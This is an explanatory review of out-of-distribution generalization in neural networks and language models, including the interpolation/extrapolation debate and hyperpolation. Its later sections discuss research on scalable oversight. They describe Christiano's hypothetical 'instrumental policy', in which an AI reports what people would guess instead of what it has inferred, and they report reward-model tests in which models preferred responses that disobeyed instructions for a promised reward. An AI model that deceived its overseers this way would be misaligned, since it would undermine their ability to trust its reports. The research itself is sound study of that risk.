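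The measurements have some weaknesses. For the Amazon reviews, Kang and colleagues kept only new reviews that the network misclassified, which may exaggerate the drift. They also point out that their score measures how easily a test set can be told apart from the training data, which is not quite the same as how unfamiliar it is to the network. A test set containing only one type of training image would score high, although the network would handle it well.

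Kang and colleagues propose that each layer's weights respond strongly only to a narrow set of patterns common in the training data. The representation of an unfamiliar input lies largely outside those patterns, so it shrinks as it passes through the layers, until the biases dominate the output. Because the biases do not depend on the input, the output is nearly constant. When the researchers set a late layer's representation to zero and computed the output, it was close to the optimal constant.

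They also found exceptions. Adversarial images, which an attacker alters to cause errors, produced larger representations than normal images and pushed the outputs further from the constant. When a network estimated ages from photographs, its predictions moved towards the constant if the pictures were blurred, but away from it if they contained impulse noise (scattered stray pixels). The network predicted higher ages for noisier pictures, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

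The drift can be useful if the constant is a cautious answer. In one experiment by Kang and colleagues, a network could either assign an image to one of ten classes, earning 1 point if right and losing 4 if wrong, or abstain for 0 points. A random guess earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average. The network was trained to predict the reward of each option, so its optimal constant was −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining. As the images became less familiar, its predictions approached these values and it abstained more often.

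An ordinary classifier drifts towards equal probabilities for all classes but still has to choose one. On four datasets, the classifier and the reward predictor did about equally well on familiar images, but the reward predictor did increasingly better as images became less familiar. It would not reliably protect against adversarial images, because they make the outputs drift in the opposite direction.

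### Which pattern to expect

Rocha and colleagues argue that each finding is correct in its own setting. They expect the straight line from networks with few inputs, no normalization and an output that can be any number. Probabilities cannot grow without limit, normalization can limit the numbers inside the network, and with many inputs the representation can shrink as Kang and colleagues describe. But normalization cannot be the whole explanation, because Kang and colleagues saw similar shrinking in networks without it.

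The way an input differs from the training data probably matters too. Moving from x = 3 to x = 10 makes a familiar signal larger, and a ReLU network without biases multiplies its output by ten when its input is ten times as large. Blurring a photograph changes the pattern without making the pixel values much larger, so the weights respond less. Kang and colleagues' theorem for their mechanism covers only inputs up to a fixed size. The x² example has a single input that can only become larger or smaller, so 51 is a much better forecast of the network's answer than 3. If the network had to read x from a photograph of a dial, a badly blurred photograph might well produce an answer near 3.

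Rocha and colleagues give two conditions for accurate extrapolation at any distance. The network must be able to represent the true function exactly, and the training data must be enough to identify that function among all those the network can represent. A ReLU network cannot represent x² exactly, so x² fails the first condition. The network can represent |x| and will extrapolate it correctly from data on both sides of the corner. It can also represent a sawtooth function with fifty teeth, but if the data cover only three, it will not continue with the other forty-seven.

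They go further and say that a model generalizes outside its training distribution only when it computes something structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. That seems too strong if an approximate answer is good enough. At x = 3.5, for example, the straight line is only 2% off.

They also consider the constant prediction more dangerous in some respects, because it looks plausible. If the power company's model extended a steep line to 45 degrees, it might predict more demand than the city's cables could carry, and somebody would probably notice. If it predicted average demand on the hottest day ever recorded, the number would look normal.

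### The same data, another random seed

A network's random starting weights depend on a number called the seed. Networks that differ only in their seeds can give the same outputs on the training data but different outputs elsewhere. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, trained 100 small networks on two examples, labelling the input 0 as class 0 and the input 1 as class 1. All of them learned the examples, but their outputs between 0 and 1 varied widely from seed to seed, so outputs can be unpredictable even near the training data.

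When Müller and colleagues added a little random noise to the training inputs, the outputs for values between the original inputs became much more predictable. With noise, values such as 0.3 occasionally appear in training, so the data partly constrain the outputs for them.

The effect also occurs in language models. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) describes 100 versions of BERT, an early language model. The versions scored similarly on sentences like those in training, but their accuracy on one category of unfamiliar sentences in a syntax test ranged from 4% to 76%. A good score on familiar data therefore did not show which version would generalize.

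Several trained networks may agree on an answer only because they share an inductive bias, though disagreement among them is a warning. For example, any number of ReLU networks could predict about 51 for 10², which is 100. Rocha and colleagues tested groups of networks on a wave whose frequency changes with the distance from its centre. Someone who recovered the exact formula from the training data could have answered 56.3% of the distant questions, but the groups of networks were confidently wrong on these questions.

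### Learning new tasks from a prompt

A transformer can also learn a task from a few solved examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This in-context learning raises the question of whether a model can learn kinds of tasks that were not in its training data.

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, tested this with linear functions of ten inputs. Each task is a list of ten weights, which one can picture as a point on the surface of a sphere in ten-dimensional space. The training tasks all came from a cap around one pole. The angle from the pole to the edge of the cap measures how diverse they were. At 90 degrees the cap covers half the sphere, and at 180 degrees it covers all of it.

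When the cap was smaller than about 120 degrees, the transformers did well on new tasks inside it and worse on tasks outside it. Above 120 degrees, they did about equally well on the whole sphere, including tasks almost opposite the pole. When the examples contained noise, the threshold rose to about 135 degrees. The threshold stayed near 120 degrees for transformers with two, three or ten layers and for problems with fewer inputs.

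The training tasks covered more of the sphere than the angle suggests. A 120-degree cap covers about 94% of the surface in ten dimensions and 75% in three. The threshold was about the same in both, so the share covered does not determine it. Some generalization beyond the cap began at 45 degrees, where the cap covers less than 1% of the ten-dimensional sphere.

The number of different tasks mattered too. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models, each on between 4 and 2,048 tasks. Models trained on too few tasks failed on new tasks even inside the cap. Models trained on many tasks from a small cap handled new tasks inside it but not outside. Models did well everywhere only when their training tasks were both numerous and diverse.

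How a model does this is still unclear. Müller and colleagues explain in-context learning as approximate Bayesian reasoning, in which the model averages the functions from its training, giving more weight to those that fit the prompt. They trained a transformer on waves and on sloping lines, but never on the two combined, and it could then continue a gently sloping wave, which is an average of the two. Averaging has limits, and more evidence can make the predictions worse. Suppose a Bayesian assumes that a coin lands heads either 30% or 60% of the time. If the coin is actually fair, more tosses will make the Bayesian increasingly certain of 60%.

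But Goddard and colleagues point out that an ideal Bayesian who expected only tasks from the cap would never conclude that a task lay outside it. Their transformers did not match this ideal, which is why they beat it on tasks outside the cap.

Larger numbers cause larger errors than new directions do. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, trained transformers on polynomials with coefficients between −1 and 1. For straight lines, the mean squared error was 0.000009 on coefficients from that range and 0.62 when the range was three times as wide. When it was ten times as wide, the error was 27, compared with about 44 for always answering zero. Ordinary least squares, given the same examples, recovers the lines exactly at any scale.

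One reason is that a transformer usually normalizes its last representation, which bounds its output. *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* reports limits of about ±13.7 for a larger model and ±12 for a smaller one, and conjectures that the most extreme training values determine these limits. Naim and colleagues then trained a model without the final normalization, and its error still rose sharply. They found that on unfamiliar prompts, the model's attention, which weights the examples, can concentrate on just a few of them.

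*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) analyses transformers that make predictions from tables of data. If an input is so unusual that attention gives every example in the table the same weight, the model makes the same prediction for every such input.

### How much carries over to large language models

The results on straight lines do not carry over directly to large language models. These models take text as input, so it is unclear what going ten times as far in the same direction would mean. They output a probability for each possible next piece of text, and a probability cannot grow without limit.

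The drift towards a default answer has a counterpart in language models. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested for it in Llama 2 7B, a small model by the standards of 2026. They included some questions that the model could not already answer in its finetuning, a form of post-training. They expected the model to learn a blind guess for these and reuse it on other unfamiliar questions. In one version of a multiple-choice test, the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were half B and half C. As new questions became less familiar, the model's answers approached the same mixture.

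Trainers can therefore partly choose this default. When they labelled unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know", the model gave that answer more often on unfamiliar test questions. When they assigned the same number of these labels regardless of familiarity, the model's use of the phrase did not depend on familiarity.

Rewards had a similar effect. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess among four options averaged −1.75 points. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, and abstained when there was no penalty for doing so. These questions had known answers, so the unfamiliar ones were new to the model but not to humans.

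Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, compared language models from the same family that differed in size and training. When uncertain, the weaker models tended to default to repeating themselves and the more advanced ones to producing plausible falsehoods, which may be harder to notice.

Larger language models trained from different random seeds may differ less in their predictions, at least on ordinary text. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* that larger models' predictions became more alike late in training, while smaller models' did not. Predictions converged less reliably for rare words than for common ones, which suggests that models agree least where data are scarce.

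Goddard and colleagues' threshold is difficult to test in a large language model because nobody knows how to measure the angle between tasks such as translating a poem and proving a theorem. Experiments with simple functions are possible. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) describes a language model that received two points on a bell curve and had to predict its values at inputs far outside the usual range. The model correctly predicted values near zero, but the prompt had identified the function as a bell curve, and a model that defaulted to zero would have given the same answers.

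A language model that recognises the examples between −3 and 3 as squares can apply that rule and answer 100, which avoids the straight line and the constant. Its answer is correct only if it chooses the right rule, which is easy here because squares are common in its training text. For a law that nobody has written down, the model would have to find the rule itself, and none of these experiments shows how often it would choose correctly.

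## From 2021: the dispute over interpolation and extrapolation

Researchers often explain failures such as the wrong answer for 10² by saying that neural networks can interpolate but not extrapolate. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) rejected this explanation, arguing that image networks almost always extrapolate by the usual geometric definition, including when they are right. Others replied that this was the wrong definition, and much of the dispute has been about what "interpolation" and "extrapolation" should mean.

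### Most new points are outside the hull

In symbols, a new input x lies in the convex hull of the training inputs if

$$x = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

Balestriero and colleagues call prediction at such a point interpolation and prediction anywhere else extrapolation. (Some researchers also say that a model "interpolates" when it fits its training data with zero error, which is a different matter.)

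With a single input, the hull is just the range of the data. Suppose the power company has 1,000 records and the climate is stable. Tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,001 days, so the chance that it sets a new high or low is 2 in 1,001, or about 0.2%. Now suppose the company measures 1,000 unrelated quantities every day. The chance that tomorrow sets a record in at least one of them is

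$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2}{1001}\right)^{1000} \approx 86\%$$

and every such day is outside the hull. A day that sets no record at all can still be outside, for example because it is both hotter and drier than any recorded day that was nearly as hot.

The climate has not changed in this example, so tomorrow's weather comes from the same distribution as the records and lies within its support. Predicting it counts as extrapolation if that means going outside the convex hull of the records, but not if it means going outside the distribution's support.

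Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem on how much data it would take to avoid this. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, they state that a new point almost surely falls inside the hull, as d grows, if the number of training points N satisfies

$$N > \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

and almost surely falls outside if N is smaller. For d = 100, the threshold is about $10^{13}$ points.

A ball actually requires far more points. The chance that a new point falls inside the hull is the share of the ball's volume that the hull fills, and *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (2020) cites a proof by Pivovarov that filling the ball takes roughly $d^{d/2}$ points, or $10^{100}$ for d = 100. The smaller figure seems to belong to an easier event, in which any one of the sampled points, probably an unusually central one, falls inside the hull of the others. The larger figure strengthens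 the argument because it makes interpolation even rarer. The shape also matters, since for a cube, a number of points that grows only exponentially with d is enough.

The effect is already visible in a few dimensions. In a blog post also called *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Ruis repeated the paper's simulations with points from a bell-shaped distribution. For a new point to have an even chance of being inside the hull, it takes about 10 training points in two dimensions and about 250 in seven.

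One might hope that a network's representations bring new images back inside. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with ResNet18, an image network that turns each picture into 512 numbers. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers at random and counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images. For ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, the shares were:

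| Representation | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained ResNet18 | 90% | 26% | 1% |
| Untrained ResNet18 | 91% | 30% | 3% |
| Random sums of pixels | 81% | 48% | 22% |

If an image is a weighted average of training images in all 512 numbers, it is also a weighted average of them in any 30 of those numbers. So at most about 1% of test images can be inside the full hull, although the trained network labels most ImageNet test images correctly.

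The first two rows of the table are nearly the same, so training hardly changes the share of images inside the hull, even though it turns a network that recognises nothing into one that recognises most photographs. That share depends mainly on how many numbers one looks at.

### The reply: interpolation along a curved surface

François Chollet, who created the neural-network library Keras, is the best-known defender of the view that networks interpolate. In his textbook with Matthew Watson, *Deep Learning with Python, Third Edition* (2025), he writes that "deep nets generalize via interpolation on a manifold", which is a smooth curve or surface, possibly with many dimensions, inside a larger space. He means interpolation that follows the manifold, not averaging in a straight line.

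*Deep Learning with Python* uses handwritten digits as its main example. A 28-by-28-pixel picture with 256 shades of grey can take 256⁷⁸⁴ forms, and almost none look like a digit. The book describes the few that do as a connected surface. One can change a 3 into an 8 in small steps along this surface, and every picture on the way still looks like handwriting, but averaging the pixels of the 3 and the 8 usually gives something that is not a digit. On this view, a network handles a new digit because training examples lie close by on the surface.

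Chollet thinks this explains both why networks work and why they fail. In his view, interpolation helps only with inputs very close to familiar ones, which he calls local generalization, and the training data must cover the whole surface densely. His example, in a later chapter of the book, is landing a rocket on the moon. A network would need thousands or millions of trial launches to learn the right settings, while people can derive them from physics and succeed within a few attempts. Balestriero and colleagues hold that networks extrapolate constantly and often do it well, while Chollet holds that they only interpolate and that this limits them.

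Balestriero and colleagues expected an objection about curved surfaces, so they sampled points from a one-dimensional curve that winds through a space of up to seven dimensions. Although one number was enough to locate any point on the curve, the amount of data needed to keep new points inside the hull still grew exponentially with the dimension of the space. When they placed flat four-dimensional data in a larger space, the extra dimensions made no difference. The amount of data needed thus depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data.

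This experiment measures a different kind of interpolation from the one Chollet claims, so it does not refute him. Suppose the power company records the time of day as the position of a hand's tip on a 24-hour clock face. The positions form a circle, and no point on a circle is a weighted average of other points on it. Even if the company has records for every minute of the day except 14:05, that time lies outside the hull of the records. But it lies between 14:04 and 14:06 along the circle, and the company could easily predict demand for it.

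The test on representations is more of a problem for him. The book compares the data surface to a sheet of paper crumpled into a ball, which the network learns to smooth out. If ResNet18 had smoothed its photographs into a flat sheet of only a few dimensions, new photographs would have stayed inside the hull no matter how many of the 512 numbers were used, as they did in the flat four-dimensional test. Instead, the share inside the hull fell to 1%, so either the sheet has many dimensions or it is still curved in the network's last representation.

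Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, looked for a curved sheet of this kind. He trained networks to recognise handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Each network's last representation of an image had 128 numbers. He then trained a second network, an autoencoder, to compress the 128 numbers to 2, 4, 8 or 16 and restore them, and fed the restored numbers into the original, unchanged classifier. If the classifier did as well as before, the compression had kept all the information it used.

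Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to describe how a network represented an image, and more accurate networks needed fewer. In the space defined by these numbers, the great majority of test images lay inside the convex hull of the training images. Bonnasse-Gahot concludes that the networks do interpolate, even by Balestriero and colleagues' definition, provided that definition is applied in the right space.

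There are two reasons for caution about this conclusion. First, compressing data can move points from outside a hull to inside it. Balestriero and colleagues showed this with the 256 corners of an eight-dimensional cube, none of which is a weighted average of the others. They tried eight popular methods for drawing such data in two dimensions, and none preserved this property. Bonnasse-Gahot's check on the classifier shows that his compression kept the information needed for the labels, but not that it preserved the hull. Second, with tens of thousands of training images and so few dimensions, a test image will almost always fall inside the hull. Even when each image was represented by ten random numbers from an untrained network, 91% of ImageNet's test images fell inside. The more informative result is that a good classifier uses so few dimensions.

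These were small networks and simple images. Watson and Chollet say that natural language also lies on a low-dimensional surface, but nobody has mapped that surface for a large language model. Without a map, anyone can explain a success afterwards as interpolation by supposing that the training data contained something close enough. The book does make one testable prediction, that language models are helpless when a problem has no direct equivalent in their training data. The conjectures that AI systems settled in 2026 count against this, unless someone can identify the equivalents.

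### Hyperpolation: leaving the data's dimensions

Both sides of this argument divide predictions into interpolation and extrapolation. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (Ord, 2024) adds a third kind, hyperpolation. It uses the affine hull, which has the same formula as the convex hull except that the weights may be negative or larger than 1, as long as they still add up to 1. The affine hull of two points is the whole line through them, and the affine hull of three points that are not in a line is a whole plane. Prediction inside the convex hull is interpolation, prediction outside the convex hull but inside the affine hull is extrapolation, and prediction outside the affine hull is hyperpolation.

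Suppose the power company has always charged 20 cents per unit, so every record pairs some temperature with that price. A forecast for 45 degrees at 20 cents is extrapolation. With weights of −1.5 and 2.5, days of 20 and 30 degrees combine to give exactly 45:

$$-1.5 \times 20 + 2.5 \times 30 = 45$$

The same weights applied to the price give 20 cents again, as would any weights that add up to 1. No such weighting of the records gives 30 cents, so a forecast for an ordinary 25-degree day at 30 cents is hyperpolation.

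It may seem that the records can say nothing at all about a new price. Ord's main example shows how data might help in such a case. Suppose scientists measure a wavy curve very precisely and find that it follows

$$f(x) = \cos\sqrt{x^2 + 400}$$

The number 400 looks arbitrary, but it is 20². Replacing it with y² gives

$$f(x, y) = \cos\sqrt{x^2 + y^2}$$

which is the cosine of the distance from the centre. This surface looks like the ripples around a pebble dropped into a pool, and the original curve is a straight cut through the ripples, 20 units from the centre. The surface has a simpler formula than the slice. Ord suggests that even someone who had never heard of a second dimension might have reason to propose it, because it would explain the 400.

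The data alone do not determine this answer. If the measurements lie along the line y = −20, three surfaces that fit them perfectly give different values at the point (0, 0). The ripple gives 1. Its mirror image, centred on the other side of the line, gives −0.67. The surface that repeats the same curve at every y, which Ord calls extrusion, gives 0.41. Choosing the ripple requires a preference for simple functions, an inductive bias like those that decide ordinary extrapolation. Ord accepts that the problem has no unique solution and points out that interpolation doesn't have one either.

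The ripple is also an unusually helpful case because the straight cut crosses the circles at many distances and angles, so the measurements contain evidence that only distance matters. Ord's other mathematical example, a hyperbola read as a slice of a cone, has the same advantage. In the comments on a forum post about Ord's paper, one reader objected that interpolation works for any set of points, whereas the paper shows hyperpolation only for slices of something simpler. Another replied that extrusion always works but is "boring". For the power company, extrusion would mean assuming that price has no effect on demand. Ord concedes that slices of a simpler whole may be the only cases with a best answer other than extrusion.

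The definition also has a practical difficulty. Ruis explains that a random new point almost never lies in the flat space through the earlier ones, so each point adds a dimension until the data span the whole space. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, each made up of 3,072 numbers. If the pictures are in general position, the affine hull of any 3,073 of them fills the whole space, leaving nothing to hyperpolate. Adding one record at 20.01 cents would likewise make the company's data span the whole space. A forecast for 30 cents would then count as extrapolation, though the company would know almost nothing more about how customers respond to prices. One of Ord's open questions is whether it matters in practice that the data have exactly zero thickness in the new dimension.

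To deal with this, he extends the idea to curved surfaces. Interpolation and extrapolation follow the surface on which the data lie, and hyperpolation moves away from it. For example, the positions of mobile phones form a thin shell around the Earth. Predicting what happens in a town without records means moving along the shell, while predicting what happens 1,000 km above the ground means leaving it. This version fits real data much better, but it is less exact, because real data lie only near a surface and someone has to decide how far from the surface a point must be to count as off it. On a closed surface such as a sphere, the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation also becomes unclear, since a ring of points has two sides and either could be the inside.

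Ord suspects that networks fail badly off the surface, but he reports no measurements. He also discusses some video generators that seem to succeed. They continue a single photograph as a film, which extends the picture into time, a dimension it does not have. They can do this because they learned from many films. The result is hyperpolation relative to the photograph but, Ord presumes, mostly interpolation and extrapolation relative to the training data. The category therefore depends on what counts as the data. This matters for any model that works from examples in its prompt, since the prompt and the training set are both data.

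### Three kinds of creativity

Ord connects hyperpolation to the work of Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist who distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an existing style or set of rules, such as a new sonnet or a new chess opening. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, and Boden describes it in a passage Ord quotes as "altering, adding, or deleting dimensions of the original conceptual space".

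Hyperpolation is a close but partial match for transformational creativity, because it includes adding a dimension but not deleting one or replacing one with another. Ord's examples of scientific ideas outside the old space include quantum mechanics, Mendelian inheritance and non-Euclidean geometry. Before the nineteenth century, geometry assumed that exactly one parallel to a line runs through any point not on the line. Treating that number as variable is rather like noticing that the company's price has always been 20 cents.

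It is tempting to match the other two kinds with interpolation and extrapolation. Ord does describe a work that remixes existing ones as a sort of interpolation, and a parody that exaggerates Oscar Wilde's style as an extrapolation. The hot public holiday shows that the first match is loose. Give each day two numbers, one for heat and one for whether it is a holiday, both 0 or 1. The records contain (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the new day is

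$$(1, 1) = (1, 0) + (0, 1) - (0, 0)$$

The weights add up to 1, but one is negative. This simple combination of two familiar things is outside the convex hull, so it is extrapolation by Ord's definition.

The comparison is only an analogy, because nobody can write down the dimensions of the space of ideas. A system that writes text does not need to know them, since new arrangements of old symbols can have entirely new meanings. Ord compares writing with evolution, where random changes to a sequence of DNA letters can produce an animal unlike any before it. He also notes that one could explain Darwin's theory using only words from the King James Bible, although the theory goes well beyond the ideas in it.

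Most such arrangements are worthless, so something has to pick out the good ones. In evolution, the environment does this, because organisms that function badly leave fewer offspring. Ord thinks judging quality is the harder part for AI, since a model learns what is good from examples and has none in the new region. In 2024, he knew of no new results in mathematics or science from foundation models, and he thought this difficulty was a likely reason for their lack of originality. A system with a proof checker can tell correct proofs from incorrect ones without such examples.

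### Distance predicts errors better than the hull

Bonnasse-Gahot also tested directly whether being inside the hull helps the network label an image correctly. When he compressed the representations to 16 numbers instead of 4 or 8, about half of the test images fell inside the hull, so he could compare them with those outside. He recorded whether each image was inside, how far it was from the nearest training image, and whether the network had labelled it correctly.

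Distance was the better guide. Correctly labelled images were closer to the training data than mislabelled ones, both inside and outside the hull. Once he had taken distance into account, being inside improved the odds in some combinations of network and dataset, but not reliably. (The fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 departed from the pattern for some measures of distance, but they performed poorly anyway.)

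The guarantee for curves of limited steepness gives one reason to expect this. Suppose the company's records cover 0 to 10 degrees and 20 to 30 degrees, and demand changes by at most 50 megawatts per degree. Two curves that agree on all the records can differ by up to 2 × 50 × 5 = 500 megawatts at 15 degrees, inside the hull, but by at most 2 × 50 × 1 = 100 megawatts at 31 degrees, outside it. The limit depends on the distance to the nearest record, not on whether the temperature is inside the hull.

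The two sides agree on this point, although they still disagree about terminology. Balestriero and colleagues deny that the hull indicates how well a model will generalize, and Bonnasse-Gahot, who thinks networks interpolate, finds that it hardly matters whether an image is inside the hull. Knowing only that a task is extrapolation in this sense is therefore of very little help in predicting whether a model will fail at it.

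Distance from the training data does not fully predict whether a model will be accurate either. Bonnasse-Gahot's test images came from the same distribution as his training images, so his results cover only ordinary variation, not inputs outside the support of that distribution. A network can mislabel an adversarial image that differs from a correctly labelled photograph by changes too small to notice. The linear fit to planetary orbits, however, stayed accurate well beyond its data.

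## From 2021: training on checkable questions to get answers to uncheckable ones

A language model may work out the answer to a question but not report it. Training can reward true answers only when someone can recognise them, so the model's behaviour on other questions depends on what it learned from the checkable ones. In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed experiments to test whether honesty on checkable questions carries over to uncheckable ones.

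His example is a model that has read a great deal of English and French but few translations between them. The trainers want it to answer questions in English about French sentences. With a dictionary and a grammar book, they can check its answers about grammar and word meanings, but not about tone, such as whether the writer is angry or sad. They train the model on the questions they can check. Bilingual judges then grade its answers about tone.

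The model already uses tone to predict French text, since an angry letter continues differently from a sad one. If its answers about tone are wrong, it has probably still learned to recognize tone. The experiment therefore tests whether the model's answers reflect what it has learned.

Christiano wanted to use only three to five kinds of question, because he thinks the real problem has only a few large steps. People answer some questions quickly and others after careful thought. On harder ones, careful people make mistakes that a very thorough analysis would catch, and on the hardest they never get the right answer. He put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%. He also saw a weakness in using questions about French as the example. Internet text contains many honest answers to such questions, which might teach the model the right behaviour before the experiment starts, but it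 contains none to questions no human can answer. A cleaner test would use a model that plays a computer game and has never read anything about it.

### Two policies that fit the same labels

In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano gives an example of his worry. A developer trains one AI system both to make money and to answer questions about the world, but trains it to answer using only questions that people can answer reliably. The system could match the training answers by putting what it has worked out into plain language, which Christiano calls the intended policy. It could also match them by predicting what a person would answer. This is a case of what he calls the instrumental policy, which gives whatever answer scores well in training.

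If all the labels are correct, both policies fit them perfectly. They differ on questions people could not have answered. Suppose the system buys a stock because it has inferred that the executives of two companies are secretly discussing a merger. Under the first policy it reports the talks, and under the second it gives the explanation an outside observer would have guessed.

This resembles the case of the sine and its polynomial, which agree wherever there are data, but here there are two reasons to expect training to favour the wrong function. First, people make predictable mistakes. If 2% of the labels are wrong in a predictable way, a truthful system loses points on that 2% and a system that predicts the labellers does not. Second, a system that makes money among people needs to predict people anyway, and it can reuse that ability to answer questions. To answer truthfully, it might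 have to learn from scratch how to translate its own representations into English.

Christiano also suggested rewarding plausible answers to questions nobody can check. For example, a trainer who cannot judge tone can still reject an answer about tone that only translates a word. This removes nonsense, but convincing false answers pass as easily as true ones. He hoped that if training enforced the truth about grammar and definitions, the easiest thing for the model to learn might be to tell the truth about everything. One reader of the proposal put the chance of a negative result above 80%, and warned that rewarding plausibility would make answers much more plausible but only somewhat more correct.

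### Learning the prior

A year earlier, Christiano had proposed a method called learning the prior to avoid relying on a network's generalization to new kinds of question. People decide how the old data bear on the new questions, and the network only has to imitate those people.

Suppose the power company wants forecasts for days above 30 degrees and has more records than anyone could study. The method would work as follows:

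1. A search algorithm proposes a text Z of a few pages, with background facts and estimates about how demand responds to heat.
2. People judge how plausible Z is on its face, which gives a prior probability, Prior(Z).
3. People forecast the demand on individual days, taking Z as true. Some of these days come from the records and some are the new hot days. A network f learns to imitate the forecasts.
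4. The algorithm changes Z to make the following sum over the recorded days as large as possible:

$$\log \text{Prior}(Z) + \sum_i \log f(y_i \mid x_i, Z)$$

5. The company uses f with the best text to forecast demand on the remaining hot days.

The first term rewards plausibility and the second rewards agreement with the records. Suppose people find text A a thousand times as plausible as text B, but B assigns 1% more probability to each day's recorded demand. A's advantage from plausibility is log 1,000, or about 6.9. B gains about 5.0 from 500 records, so A scores higher, but B gains about 10 from 1,000 records and overtakes it. If the texts differ only about demand above 30 degrees, the records can't distinguish them, and the more plausible text scores higher. Human judgment thus replaces the network's inductive bias. It can also be wrong, but people can read and criticise it.

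The network learns to imitate people on a random sample of the hot days themselves, so it never has to extrapolate beyond the kinds of days in its training data. A random sample can still miss rare errors. If 1,000 checked forecasts contain no mistake, the true error rate could still be around 0.3%, or 3,000 mistakes in a million forecasts.

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* describes the goal as answers like those a human would give after learning from all the model's data, and calls the method more of a research proposal than an algorithm. The main difficulty is Z, the representation of background knowledge. For the method to compete with a network trained directly on the records, Z has to contain everything useful that the network would learn, and Christiano expects it to be about as large as the network's own parameters. Reading 30 billion parameters at 250 a minute,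 day and night, would take almost 230 years. *Notes on Learning the Prior* also treats representing this knowledge as the central issue.

Christiano suggested letting a second network store Z and produce any passage on demand, while AI assistants help people judge Z. A commenter objected that the forecasts would then depend on how the assistants behave on new questions, which the method was meant to avoid. Christiano was not sure they would, because training could make the assistants consult every passage they later need. By then, however, he was less optimistic about compressing so much knowledge into another network.

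### Testing reward models on unfamiliar instructions

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) ran larger experiments on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Nobody can directly measure how a reward model does on questions that nobody can judge. The researchers proposed to predict its performance there from how it handles loosely similar changes in the questions, where people can measure the results, much as engineers test aircraft parts in a wind tunnel.

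They built 69 distribution shifts in eight categories, each pairing a source dataset for training with a target dataset for testing. Every example is an instruction with two responses, and the reward model has to pick the one that follows the instruction better, so random guessing is right half the time. Most of the results are for LLaMA-30B, a language model with about 30 billion parameters.

The model sometimes did well even when the test questions were very different from its training. After training on Python programming, it was right on 84% of questions about US history. After training on easy visual puzzles, it was right on about 75% of much harder ones. A natural explanation is that the model had learned to judge whether a response follows the instruction.

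Two of the categories were designed to test that conclusion, and the model did much worse on them. In one dataset, the instruction mentions a reward for disobeying it. For example, it asks for the name of an animal that barks, written without capital letters, but adds that an answer in capitals would earn $100. A model trained on ordinary instructions preferred blatantly disobedient responses in such cases. It also favoured common human misconceptions, and it preferred accurate answers even when the instruction explicitly asked for inaccurate ones.

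Clymer and colleagues compared the trained model with a simple rule that needs no training on instructions, which is to pick the response that is more predictable to the original language model. Across all the shifts, the trained model picked the response that better followed the instruction 66% of the time and the more predictable response 70% of the time. It is less clear whether it had learned to use predictability itself. If it had, it would probably have copied the rule's mistakes more often when the rule had worked well on the training data, but that correlation was only 0.2.

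For a benchmark, the researchers picked 15 varied shifts on which ordinary fine-tuning had generalized badly. Ordinary fine-tuning averaged 94% when they trained on examples of the target kind, so lack of ability does not explain the errors. They then scored methods that used only the source data by how much they improved on the simple rule, relative to what the model could do. The maximum possible gain was about 48%. Ordinary fine-tuning gained 4%, and the best method, which searches for a direction in the model's representations that separates good responses from bad, gained 12%. Even the best method scored near or below chance on 6 of the 15 shifts.

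Larger models did better on the big changes of subject, but on average they did no better on the shifts designed to show whether a model had learned the wrong lesson. This counts against the hope that models will become more honest just by getting larger. However, the largest model was only about ten times the size of the smallest, and all of them are small by 2026 standards.

The results also leave Christiano's main question open. As Clymer and colleagues point out, a model could do well on all their tasks by imitating human judgment. The 69 shifts can show that a reward model has learned neither to report the truth nor to predict what people believe, but they cannot show which of the two it has learned.

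### A weak model in place of the human

In their weak-to-strong experiments, also from 2023, Burns and colleagues let a weak model stand in for the human supervisor of a stronger student. To see what the student could have done, they trained another copy of it on correct answers. Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

$$\frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

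If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the copy trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

GPT-4 achieved roughly that on language tasks. On chess puzzles, students with the weakest supervisors recovered almost nothing, and for reward models the share recovered was usually around 10%. Adding a term to the training objective that lets the student stay confident when it disagrees with its supervisor brought GPT-4 close to the level of GPT-3.5 on the language tasks.

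Burns and colleagues gave two reasons their setup may be too easy. GPT-4's pretraining data contain people's answers to similar tasks, but nobody has written down answers to tasks beyond human ability. A future model may also be much better at predicting human mistakes than GPT-4 is at predicting a small model's mistakes. Christiano had already raised this second concern, and a theory published the following year starts from it.

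### When unlabelled inputs have labelled neighbours

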